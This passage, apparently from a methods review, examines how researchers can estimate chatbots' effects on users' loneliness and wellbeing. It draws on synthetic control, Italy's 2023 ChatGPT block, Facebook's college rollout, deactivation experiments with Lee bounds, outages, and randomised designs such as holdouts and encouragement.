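If the affected region is lonelier than every donor, no weighted average of them can match it. Abadie advises against using the original synthetic control method when the match is poor. In *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018), Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein propose correcting the estimate instead.

*Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) sets out the steps. Researchers calculate the usual weights, then use the donors to fit a model that predicts later scores from earlier ones. Suppose the synthetic control was 1 point less lonely than the region before the block, and the model predicts that this difference would shrink to 0.8 points afterwards. The researchers then add 0.8 points to the synthetic control's later score. In effect, the correction allows some negative weights, which *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (2026) describes as limited extrapolation.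 The correction is only as good as the model's predictions for a place unlike any of the donors.

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) combines synthetic control with difference in differences. The synthetic control only has to move in parallel with the affected place, so it can be higher or lower by a constant amount. If a region was always 3 points lonelier than its synthetic control before a block and is 2 points lonelier afterwards, the estimated effect is −1. The method also gives more weight to the earlier periods that best predict the donors' later scores. In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), a study of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, periods close to the release counted more than periods several quarters earlier.

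### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company collected and used personal data. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024) reports that access returned on 28 April, when OpenAI complied with the authority's demands. The block was a promising natural experiment because it came suddenly, for reasons unrelated to Italians' wellbeing, and neighbouring countries kept access.

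Researchers have mostly used Italy's block of ChatGPT to study work. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Among those in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered.

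A year later, the same researchers replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison and used other measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on how much Italians produced. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with its mistakes.

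The earlier result was based on a rare outcome, since only about 2.4 percent of the programmers with an organisation released anything on a given day. Broader measures of activity in the same paper showed no significant change. Both papers covered only a few working days on each side of the block. A study of wellbeing could go wrong in the same way if it tried several measures over a short period and emphasised the one that changed.

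*Beyond Code* (2025) compares Italian programmers with French or Portuguese ones before, during and after the block. If an effect reverses when access returns, coincidence is less likely to explain it. Savat (2023), in *A cautionary tale*, describes a study that used the stock market values of Italian firms to measure the block's economic cost.

There seems to be no published study of how the block affected wellbeing, and it may be too late for a good one. The Eurobarometer survey usually measures life satisfaction across the EU only about twice a year, so it could easily miss the effects of a four-week event. Daily data such as helpline calls would fit the dates better, but few people contact a helpline because they feel slightly lonelier. ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time, so a study of the block would provide little evidence about people who have relied on a chatbot for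 years.

Many Italians probably never lost access. Kreitmeir and Raschky studied how people got around the block, using a form of synthetic control with other EU countries as donors. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. Use of Tor bridges, another way around online blocks, was about 10 percent higher that week. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Comparing Italy with its neighbours therefore estimates the effect of the block rather than the effect of doing without chatbots.

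### How non-users hide an effect

A national average includes people who never used the chatbot. Suppose 20 percent of people use it and losing it changes each user's loneliness by 0.10 SD. If nobody else is affected, the national average moves by 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.02 SD. Detecting a change of that size takes 16 / 0.02², or 40,000 people per group, by the usual sample-size rule.

| Share of people who lose access | Change in the average (SD) | People per group |
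|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 640,000 |

If half of the users get around the block, the 20 percent becomes 10 percent and the required sample quadruples. The Eurobarometer interviews about 1,000 people in most countries, so the standard error of each national average is about 0.03 SD, which is larger than the effect in the second row.

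A larger survey would not help if elections, heatwaves and other events normally move Italy about 0.03 SD away from its synthetic control between surveys.

A flat national average therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot has no effect on its users. Suppose a study finds no change in average loneliness, with a margin of error of ±0.02 SD. If a fifth of the population lost access, users' loneliness could still have risen or fallen by up to 0.10 SD on average.

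A developer can avoid most of this dilution because it knows who its users are. It could survey users in the blocked country and in several others, and build the synthetic control from the average answers of users in the other countries. It would have to choose whom to survey before the block, because afterwards the only active users in the blocked country would be people with a VPN.

### Launches in some countries but not others

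*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) uses countries without ChatGPT as a comparison to estimate how its launch affected GitHub activity. It compares the results of difference-in-differences, synthetic control and a method that combines the two. These countries are much less suitable for studying wellbeing. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those without access. When ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, Russia was at war and Iran was in the middle of mass protests. A week later, China abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. However the countries were weighted, the analysis could not separate the effects of these events on wellbeing from the effect of not having a chatbot.

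New features can provide better comparisons. OpenAI released Advanced Voice Mode to paying users in the United States in September 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until about a month later. If it had surveyed paying users weekly, it could have compared Americans with a mix of Europeans during that month. But a month is too short to learn much about loneliness. The delay also had the same reason across the EU, so anything particular to Europe that autumn would have affected the whole comparison group.

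### National restrictions on minors

Laws restricting what minors can do online last longer than Italy's block, but they may change behaviour less than their names suggest. Since December 2025, Australia has required major social media platforms to stop under-16s from having accounts. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports on surveys of children aged 10 to 15 by the country's online safety regulator. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent shortly before or around when the rule began to 42.1 percent in March and April 2026. In the later survey, 81.5 percent had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks.

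If the law caused this whole fall of 10.3 percentage points, and losing an account changes a child's wellbeing by 0.10 SD, the average for the age group would move by about 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take about 150,000 children per group. A study with a few thousand children would probably find nothing, largely because so many children kept using social media, so its result would be weak evidence about whether social media affects them.

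That law covers social media, and Australia's newer chatbot rules are narrower. *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* (Telecompaper) describes an amendment requiring services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence. Children can still use chatbots, so comparing Australia with other countries would estimate the effect of changing the product, not of removing it.

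The date is clearer in New York. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that a law against 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Other US states without similar laws could serve as donors. The weights depend only on data from before the event, so researchers could publish them before the law takes effect to show that they didn't choose donors to suit the result.

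But companies may find it easier to change their chatbots for all American teenagers than for those in one state. The donor states would then be affected too, and there would be no gap between them and New York even if the changes helped everyone. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s leaves no unaffected country to use as a donor if it applies everywhere. Researchers would have to check whether each product also changed in the donor states before treating those states as unaffected.

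### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's rollout is the best precedent for estimating the effect of a whole community starting to use a product. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. Students needed a college email address to join, so they had to wait until Facebook came to their college.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers from 17 rounds of a national student health survey that had been running since 2000. The survey didn't follow individual students or ask whether they used Facebook, so the researchers used difference-in-differences, comparing changes at colleges where Facebook had arrived with changes at colleges where its status stayed the same.

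They found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD, with a standard error of 0.033. They estimate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, and is about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job. The effect grew over the first few semesters and was larger among students who might feel left out when they saw their peers' social lives, such as those who lived off campus.

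Dilution was only a minor problem because about 85 percent of students at colleges with Facebook had a profile. If Facebook affected only the students who joined, the average effect of 0.085 SD across all students implies an average effect of 0.10 SD on those who joined (0.085 / 0.85). Had only 20 percent joined, the same effect on each user would have moved the overall average by 0.02 SD, which is less than the study's standard error. The researchers would probably have failed to detect an effect that small, even with hundreds of thousands of answers.

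The estimate also includes effects on students who did not join, such as missing parties that their friends now organised on Facebook. Trials that pay scattered individuals to leave a platform do not measure these effects.

Effects that grow over time create a problem for studies of staggered launches. The standard regression partly compares colleges that have just received Facebook with colleges that already have it. If Facebook is still worsening mental health at the earlier colleges, the regression will understate the harm at the later ones. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with four newer methods that avoid such comparisons. These methods showed effects that increased over time, whereas the standard regression showed fairly constant effects.

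Dean Eckles, who studies social networks, raises a more basic objection in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023). He points out that Facebook didn't choose colleges at random. It began with elite universities and gave priority to places where it expected competition. Much of the useful evidence therefore comes from comparing students at places like Harvard with students at community colleges. Before Facebook arrived, students at the colleges that got it first already had worse mental health than students at the colleges that got it last, by about as much as the estimated effect. A gap that large makes the assumption of parallel trends harder to believe.

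The result also depends on including both of these groups. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040) and is no longer statistically significant. It also loses significance without the last group. Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could make the average effect look too small, because its students seemed more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer. Eckles accepts that this matters for the size of the average effect, but argues that if those students were already more vulnerable, their mental health might also have changed differently from other students' without Facebook.

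The two groups showed no clear sign of diverging before Facebook arrived, but the estimates for that period are too imprecise to rule it out. The study is still better evidence of harm than a comparison of heavy and light users, because students could not choose when Facebook came to their college. Columbia Business School describes a study of broadband in Italy with a more convincing source of variation. Towns near certain telephone exchanges got fast internet earlier, and engineers had chosen the sites of those exchanges long before the internet existed.

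ChatGPT opened to most of the world on a single day, and people took it up one by one, for their own reasons, whereas whole communities joined Facebook within weeks. Facebook also had few close substitutes in 2004, but someone without access to one chatbot can now usually find another. Universities that buy ChatGPT for all their students do create sharp start dates that differ between campuses. But most of those students could already use a free version, so comparing these universities with others would mainly estimate the effect of a better subscription.

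## Does taking the chatbot away show what it was doing?

Researchers can pay randomly chosen users to stop using a chatbot for a while, rather than wait for a government to block it. Economists have used this method, called a deactivation experiment, to study Facebook and Instagram, and Zhao and colleagues used it in 2026 to study ChatGPT. Dolan (2026) reports in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that Zhao noticed many experiments had already introduced people to AI, and wanted to study sustained use instead.

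### Two weeks without AI assistants

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users, invited the 1,250 who qualified, and enrolled 625. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, and be willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. About 84 percent of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

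The team randomly assigned 306 people to stop using chatbots for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites in Chrome. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which included those held on a phone. People who complied earned $80 for the two weeks or $5.71 for the day. Everyone answered the same surveys before and during the two weeks, including short daily ones about their mood, work and social contact.

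The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| People interacted with each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
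| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

The difference in time spent socialising was not significant on average, but it grew significantly over the two weeks. The pause had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader wellbeing. The two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely two weeks after the pause ended.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI assistants displace small exchanges with other people, even when people don't use them for company. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42 percent of the answers described an improvement and about as many described little or no change. Eight percent mentioned turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

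The team also found that people who socialised more after one week tended to be less lonely at the end, and estimated that socialising could account for part of the effect. But they randomised the pause, not the socialising, so this estimate has the same weakness as a comparison of heavy and light users.

### Why a pause is not adoption in reverse

The experiment works without a baseline because it compares ChatGPT users who stopped with users who continued. Since both groups had already used ChatGPT, it cannot detect what that earlier use did. If people had permanently lost some friends because they used ChatGPT in 2024, both groups would be lonelier, and the difference between them would be the same.

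Stopping may not undo the effect of starting, so the result doesn't mean that starting to use ChatGPT makes people 0.10 SD lonelier. The two-week pause may understate the harm if lapsed friendships take longer to recover, or overstate it if people phone old friends during those two weeks and then lose interest.

Stopping also causes problems that a person who had never started would not face. In South Korea, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users to work without language models for four days and keep a diary. Participants were frustrated by how long tasks took, and one rearranged their schedule or worked overtime. A junior developer realised he could no longer find bugs by himself. Several felt they were imposing on other people by asking for help, although two found human help more useful than AI. Someone who had never used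 a language model would have kept the skills and working habits these participants had lost.

Some of Oh and colleagues' participants put tasks off until the study was over. People can do this in any pause with a known end date, and it may leave them with more free time than stopping for good would. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours, which is some evidence that postponement doesn't explain their result, but people could have worked the same hours and postponed the harder tasks.

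Habits formed during a pause can also outlast it. Two weeks after people resumed using ChatGPT, the difference in loneliness between the groups was at least as large as before, whereas loneliness should have returned to its old level if stopping were the exact reverse of using it. The two-week group also said they were using AI much less than the controls, by 0.43 SD. Yet among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. People may have cut back on other assistants or misjudged their own use, or the records may have been too few and too variable to reveal a difference.

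Facebook use also stayed lower after a pause. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Several weeks after the experiment, those people were still using the Facebook app 22 percent less than the controls. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use, so a pause that weakens the habit could easily have lasting effects. The risk of lasting effects also rules out a cheaper design in which everyone stops using the chatbot and then resumes, and researchers compare each person's weeks with and without it. The weeks after resuming would still include some of the effect of the pause.

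An experiment that added chatbot use instead of removing it also makes it more plausible that chatbots displace human contact. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers asked half of 12,365 people to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. Compared with the other half, these people became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and spent less time in person with friends and family. But they were assigned personal conversations, whereas Zhao's participants mostly gave up help with everyday work, so the two experiments did not add and remove the same kind of use.

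### When one group answers more often

Dropout is a more serious threat to the result. In the two-week group, 263 of 306 people (85.9 percent) completed the survey at the end of the pause, compared with 237 of 319 controls (74.3 percent). The controls had paused for a day partly to prevent uneven dropout, but they had only $5.71 at stake, while the two-week group had $80.

In 2009 the economist David Lee published a method, now known as Lee bounds, for calculating how much such a gap in response rates could distort a result. He was studying job training, where researchers can compare wages only among people who have found jobs.

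The method assumes that being in the two-week group made nobody less likely to answer. In that case, the 263 respondents in that group are a mixture. Most would have answered in either group, but some would have dropped out had they been controls. Only the first kind are comparable with the controls who answered. Nobody can tell which respondents are which, but the response rates show how many extra ones there are:

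share to remove = (0.8595 − 0.7429) / 0.8595 = 13.6 percent

Researchers then recalculate the effect at two extremes, once without the loneliest 13.6 percent of respondents in the two-week group and once without the least lonely 13.6 percent. If scores are normally distributed, each removal moves the group's average by about 0.25 SD.

| If the extra respondents were | Effect on loneliness (SD) |
|---|---|
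| The loneliest in their group | −0.35 |
| Typical of their group | −0.10 |
| The least lonely in their group | +0.15 |

Even before allowing for chance, the true effect for people who would have answered in either group could be anywhere between −0.35 and +0.15, so the pause might have had no effect or made people lonelier. The later follow-up has the same problem, because 76.1 percent of the two-week group answered, compared with 65.5 percent of controls. The bounds there are about −0.42 to +0.09.

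Researchers can narrow the bounds by using the opening survey to trim people according to how their final score differs from what their first score predicts. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, the bounds at the end of the pause narrow to about −0.28 to +0.08. The bounds would exclude zero only if the correlation were above about 0.92, which is higher than we should expect for loneliness.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with the missing answers in two other ways. Their main model used every answer people gave before dropping out. As a check, they also gave more weight to respondents who resembled the people who left. For example, if only half of the very lonely controls had answered, each one who did would count twice. The check gave an estimate of similar size and in the same direction.

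Both corrections assume that answers are missing at random, meaning that people who left would have answered like people with the same recorded characteristics and earlier scores who stayed. This could easily be wrong. Someone in the control group who made new friends in the second week might have become less lonely and also too busy for surveys. Neither correction would account for this if the friendships began after that person's last answer.

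The corrections are optimistic and Lee bounds are deliberately pessimistic, so another check is to calculate how unusual the extra respondents would have to be. To produce the whole estimate of −0.10 SD, they would have to be about 0.7 SD less lonely than the rest of their group, after accounting for differences in starting scores. That difference is very large, so dropout alone probably does not explain the result. But the published p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect would no longer be statistically significant if the extra respondents were even 0.1 SD less lonely than the others.

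Lee's assumption may also fail. Some people probably dropped out because two weeks without AI was too hard, and would have stayed if asked to stop for only a day. The bounds would then be too narrow.

### Who took part and what they knew

Among those who completed the final survey, 81 percent of the two-week group and 92 percent of controls finished their pause with no detected or admitted lapse. Zhao and colleagues analysed people who lapsed as part of their assigned group, which preserves the benefits of randomisation but probably makes the estimate somewhat smaller than the effect of stopping completely. They may have missed some lapses, because they could count use of a rival assistant's phone app only if the person admitted it.

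Participants also knew how long they had stopped for. Someone who has given up a useful tool for two weeks may want to believe the break helped, or may guess that the researchers hope it did. The control group's short pause made the study's purpose harder to guess but could not hide it. Wishful answers would probably have improved reported emotional state and general wellbeing too, and neither changed significantly. They also don't easily explain why the difference in socialising grew from day to day. But people who exaggerate the benefits of a break might well exaggerate how much they have cut back since, which would fit the mismatch between reported and recorded use at the follow-up.

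The $40 condition excluded people who needed ChatGPT too much to give it up at that price. Some were probably programmers on a deadline, and others may have relied on it for emotional support. Losing it could make the second group lonelier, at least at first. The result applies to people who use ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks and can manage without it for a while. It doesn't show whether companion apps help or harm people who are attached to them.

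The study was also small for the effect it found, which was a third of the 0.3 SD that Zhao and colleagues had planned for. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than the simple sample-size rule suggests, but the standard error was still about 0.045 SD, so a difference had to be at least 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, the study would usually have found nothing significant, and any significant estimate in the right direction would have been at least 75 percent too large.

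The result is also close to the threshold for significance. The team did not adjust for testing both loneliness and emotional state, because it had named them in advance as separate hypotheses. A strict adjustment would double the p-value for loneliness from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The main analysis also departed from the registered plan, which was to compare only the first and last surveys. The follow-up result remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but it came from fewer people and has the same dropout problem.

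OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant. It had no role in the study's design, its analysis or the decision to publish, and it is unlikely to have wanted this result.

### Facebook and Instagram

Experiments on social media have been much larger and had less dropout. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta to deactivate people's accounts before the 2020 US presidential election. They also paid the control group to stop using their accounts for a short time, a feature that Zhao and colleagues later copied.

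| | ChatGPT, 2026 | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment | 625 | About 1,700 | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Pause (controls) | 14 days (1 day) | 4 weeks (none) | 6 weeks (1 week) | 6 weeks (1 week) |
| Payment for the full pause | $80 | $102 | $150 | $150 |
| Outcome | Loneliness | Subjective wellbeing | Emotional state | Emotional state |
| Improvement (SD) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
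| Gap in response rates | 12 points | Under 2% dropped out in total | About 2 points | About 2 points |

The 2020 experiments lost 10 percent of the Facebook sample and 13 percent of the Instagram sample, but dropout differed little between groups, so Lee bounds require trimming only about 2 percent of the deactivated group. This moves the average of a normally distributed outcome by about 0.05 SD instead of 0.25. The Facebook effect is just large enough that the bounds Allcott and colleagues report exclude zero. Their Instagram bounds include zero, and the Instagram effect was also no longer significant once they adjusted for the many political outcomes in the same project.

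These effects are small. The average improvement on the survey's happiness, depression and anxiety questions was equivalent to about 4 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". In an exploratory analysis, women aged 18 to 24 gained more from leaving Instagram (0.11 SD) than other groups. The effect on some users can therefore be larger even when the average is near zero.

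Allcott and colleagues also collected seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 SD in a study of 151 people to 0.47 SD in one of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11. The far larger 2020 experiments found half that average or less. They differed in other ways too, including their timing around the election and the longer pause, but the estimate for ChatGPT may well also shrink in a larger trial.

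ChatGPT's effect on emotional state, rather than on loneliness, is the closest comparison with the 2020 experiments. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, but their experiment was so small that it would usually have missed an improvement of 0.06 SD, the size of the one from leaving Facebook.

The effect of quitting also depends on what people do instead. In the 2018 experiment, people reported spending their extra hour a day on offline activities such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues tracked some participants' phones. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less a day, but their total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the Instagram estimate mostly compares Instagram with other apps. Zhao and colleagues blocked rival assistants,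 which made it harder to replace ChatGPT with something similar, but their evidence of more socialising comes from people's own reports. Phone tracking or time diaries would be useful in the next trial.

Wellbeing scores may also miss some of what people give up. After four weeks without Facebook in 2018, about 80 percent of participants agreed that the break had been good for them. But participants' news knowledge was 0.19 standard deviations lower, and they still wanted a good deal of money to stay away for another four weeks. Allcott and colleagues conclude that it isn't clear whether survey answers or the payment people ask for is the better guide to their welfare. The two measures are likely to conflict in the same way for a chatbot that makes work much easier but leaves its users slightly lonelier.

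Allcott and colleagues also used the 2020 data to test two non-experimental methods used in the chatbot surveys discussed earlier. They compared heavier and lighter users, adjusting for their characteristics, and they followed the same people over time. Both methods gave estimates that differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a strong reason to prefer even an imperfect deactivation experiment to another survey of heavy and light users.

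### Service outages

Outages take chatbots away without warning, including from people who would never have agreed to a paid pause. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, quotes a user who had a panic attack after waking up to find the site unavailable. One account can't show how common such reactions are, but a trial of willing volunteers would probably miss this kind of user.

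Outages also have some of the advantages of an experiment. Users can't choose when they happen or prepare for them, and if there are many, no single news event can explain the average change. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) used 21 full ChatGPT outages from 2023 and 2024 to study people who trade shares for themselves. Trading volume was 5.6 percent lower during outages than in the same stocks at the same time of day on the previous five trading days, and a placebo test found no significant effect. Some investors could have switched to another assistant, so losing access to every assistant may have a larger effect.

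There seems to be no comparable study of how outages affect wellbeing. The closest evidence comes from a six-hour failure of Meta's services in October 2021. In *No social media for six hours?*, Eitan and Gazit surveyed 571 adults over the next two days about the stress of losing access. The survey had no unaffected comparison group, and people had to remember how they had felt. *Outage outrage*, from Penn State's Institute for Computational and Data Sciences, describes how Facebook users flooded Twitter during the same failure, and *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyses Reddit discussions of a ChatGPT outage in December 2024. Like the protests over GPT-4o, such posts leave out people who didn't much mind.

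Even the longest outages are short. Fordham University's *ChatGPT Outage* describes one of just over five hours as among the longest since ChatGPT was launched. That is too little time for someone to revive a friendship, and it would barely affect answers to a loneliness questionnaire that covers the past few weeks. Current mood is a more suitable outcome because it can change within hours. But as with the withdrawal of GPT-4o, distress at losing a chatbot would not show whether using it had been harmful.

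A developer could measure mood by sending a one-question survey to a random sample of users every day, outside the chatbot so that it still worked during an outage. Suppose that average mood at a given time of day varies by 0.03 SD from day to day, and that 1,000 people answer during each outage and each comparison period. With 21 outages and five comparison days for each, the developer could reliably detect a change of about 0.03 SD. But if only one in ten of those people would have used the chatbot during the outage, and the outage didn't affect the rest, the average mood of that tenth would have to change by about 0.3 SD for the developer to reliably detect it.

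The developer would also have to check what caused each outage. If a service tends to fail when usage is unusually high, such as just before exams, users may already be more stressed than at the same time on previous days.

An outage takes the chatbot away from everyone at once, while a deactivation experiment takes it away from scattered individuals whose friends and colleagues still have it. People may therefore help each other more during an outage, because colleagues can't tell them to ask ChatGPT instead. But they also can't get a colleague to ask ChatGPT for them, as participants in an experiment could.

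## What can developers randomise among people who already use the product?

Developers already decide which model each person talks to, when they get an update and which features they see, and can make any of these decisions at random without taking the chatbot away. As in a deactivation experiment, the groups will have the same average history of chatbot use, so the developer doesn't need a baseline. However, the developer can't learn how starting to use the chatbot affected people.

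| Design | Effect it estimates | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Having one version instead of another for a few weeks | Misses slow effects |
| Staged rollout in random order | Getting a version now instead of later | Ends when everyone has the new version |
| Long-term holdout group | A year or more of changes combined | Can't separate the changes |
| Randomised encouragement | Using a feature, for people whom the encouragement persuades | Needs a very large sample and strong assumptions |

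### Versions, rollouts and holdouts

In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version of its product to one random group of users while another random group keeps the old one. To study wellbeing, the developer has to assign each person to one version. If it randomly assigned each conversation instead, it could compare the versions' ratings, but everyone would use both versions, so it couldn't tell how either one affected people's loneliness.

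A developer that intends to release a model to everyone can still randomise the order in which people get it. Suppose it divides its users at random into ten groups and switches one group a week. In the fifth week, half of its users have the new model and half are waiting. Comparing the two halves in the same week removes the effects of news and holidays, which comparing users before and after the switch can't do. But only the first group will have had the model for nine weeks when the last group gets it, so there is little evidence about slow effects. Users may also resent having to wait, and the comparison would include that reaction.

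A holdout group is a small random share of users who keep the old version long after everyone else has received updates. It can reveal harms that are too small to detect one update at a time. Suppose a company releases ten updates in a year, and each makes users 0.01 SD lonelier. By the usual sample-size rule, an A/B test of one update would need about 160,000 survey answers per group to detect that effect. If the effects last and add up, everyone else will be 0.10 SD lonelier than the holdout group by the end of the year, and 1,600 answers per group will be enough. If the developer surveys far more people outside the holdout group, it needs only about 800 answers from the holdout group, because nearly all the chance error comes from the smaller group.

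The holdout group would not show which updates did the harm. The developer would also have to keep an old model running for a year, and some people assigned to it would switch to a competitor. The developer should keep surveying those who switch, because leaving them out would make the groups less alike.

### What a pre-change measurement adds

A loneliness score from the week before an experiment makes the result more precise. Technology companies often use such scores through a method called CUPED, which Alex Deng and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2013:

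adjusted score = final score − θ × (earlier score − average earlier score)

Here θ is the slope from a regression of final scores on earlier ones. If the two sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.7, θ is 0.7. If the average score before the experiment was 50, someone who scored 60 then and 55 at the end gets an adjusted score of 55 − 0.7 × (60 − 50), or 48. With a correlation of 0.7, this adjustment cuts the required sample by about half, so detecting an effect of 0.05 SD takes about 3,300 people per group instead of 6,400. Subtracting the full earlier score instead would cut the sample by only 40 percent, and if the correlation were below 0.5, it would make the estimate noisier than no adjustment.

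The earlier score has to be measured before the switch. If people answer two days after getting the new model, it may already have affected them, and adjusting for that score would remove part of the effect from the estimate.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran two similar experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, one with an opening measurement and one without. In both, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes with either a caring chatbot or one that helped only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. In the first, the two groups began with average loneliness scores of 36.3 and 36.6. Afterwards, the people with the caring chatbot scored 9.6 points lower than the others, or 9.2 points lower after subtracting the opening scores.

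The opening scores barely changed the estimate, but they reduced its standard error from about 1.9 points to 1.2. Without them, the same precision would have required more than twice as many people. In the second experiment, 713 people answered only at the end, and the difference was 11.3 points. De Freitas and colleagues left out the opening questions because asking people about loneliness might make them think about it more than they normally would.

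### Encouraging people to use a feature

A developer can give people a voice mode but can't make them use it. It can instead encourage a random half of its users to try it. Suppose 55 percent of the encouraged group then use the voice mode every week, compared with 40 percent of the others, and the encouraged group is on average 0.03 SD less lonely. The 0.03 SD is the intention-to-treat effect of the encouragement. To estimate the effect of using the voice mode, the developer divides it by the change in use:

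effect on those persuaded = −0.03 / 0.15 = −0.20 SD

This works because the encouraged group contains three kinds of people. Forty percent would have used the voice mode anyway, 45 percent ignore the encouragement, and 15 percent use it because of the encouragement. If the encouragement doesn't affect loneliness in the first two kinds, the whole difference in loneliness between the groups must come from the third. Economists call the encouragement an instrumental variable. The developer doesn't need a baseline because chance decided who was encouraged. But the result applies only to the people the encouragement persuaded, not to those who would have used the voice mode anyway, who may be the most attached to it.

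Joshua Angrist, Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin set out the assumptions behind this calculation in 1996. The most fragile is that the encouragement affects loneliness only by getting people to start using the feature. If a friendly message by itself makes recipients 0.01 SD less lonely, the voice mode accounts for only 0.02 SD, and its true effect on the people persuaded to use it is −0.13 SD. The assumption also fails if people who already used the voice mode weekly start using it daily, because the calculation would attribute any change in their loneliness to the 15 percent who were persuaded.

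The encouragement must also not cause anyone to stop using the feature. Suppose it persuades 20 percent of people to use the voice mode but annoys another 5 percent, who stop using it, so use rises by 15 percentage points. If the voice mode makes the first group 0.10 SD less lonely and had been making the second group 0.20 SD lonelier, average loneliness falls by 0.03 SD. Dividing that change by the rise in use again gives −0.20 SD, twice the true benefit to the people who were persuaded.

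The developer has to compare everyone it randomly chose to encourage with everyone it did not. Comparing people who opened the message with everyone else loses the benefit of random assignment, because people who open messages differ from those who don't. The comparison also relies on the assumption that encouraging one person doesn't affect anyone else, which is false if encouraged users recommend the voice mode to friends in the other group.

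Finally, the encouragement has to change behaviour substantially. Detecting a difference of 0.03 SD takes about 17,800 people per group, whereas 400 per group would be enough if the developer could assign the voice mode directly. If the encouragement raised use by only 3 percentage points, the developer would need about 440,000 per group. In that case, if the message itself changed the outcome by 0.01 SD, the estimate would shift by 0.33 SD.

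A developer could also encourage people to use the chatbot less, for instance by sending reminders to take a break. The developer could then estimate the effect of continued use on people who respond to reminders, without paying anyone to stop.

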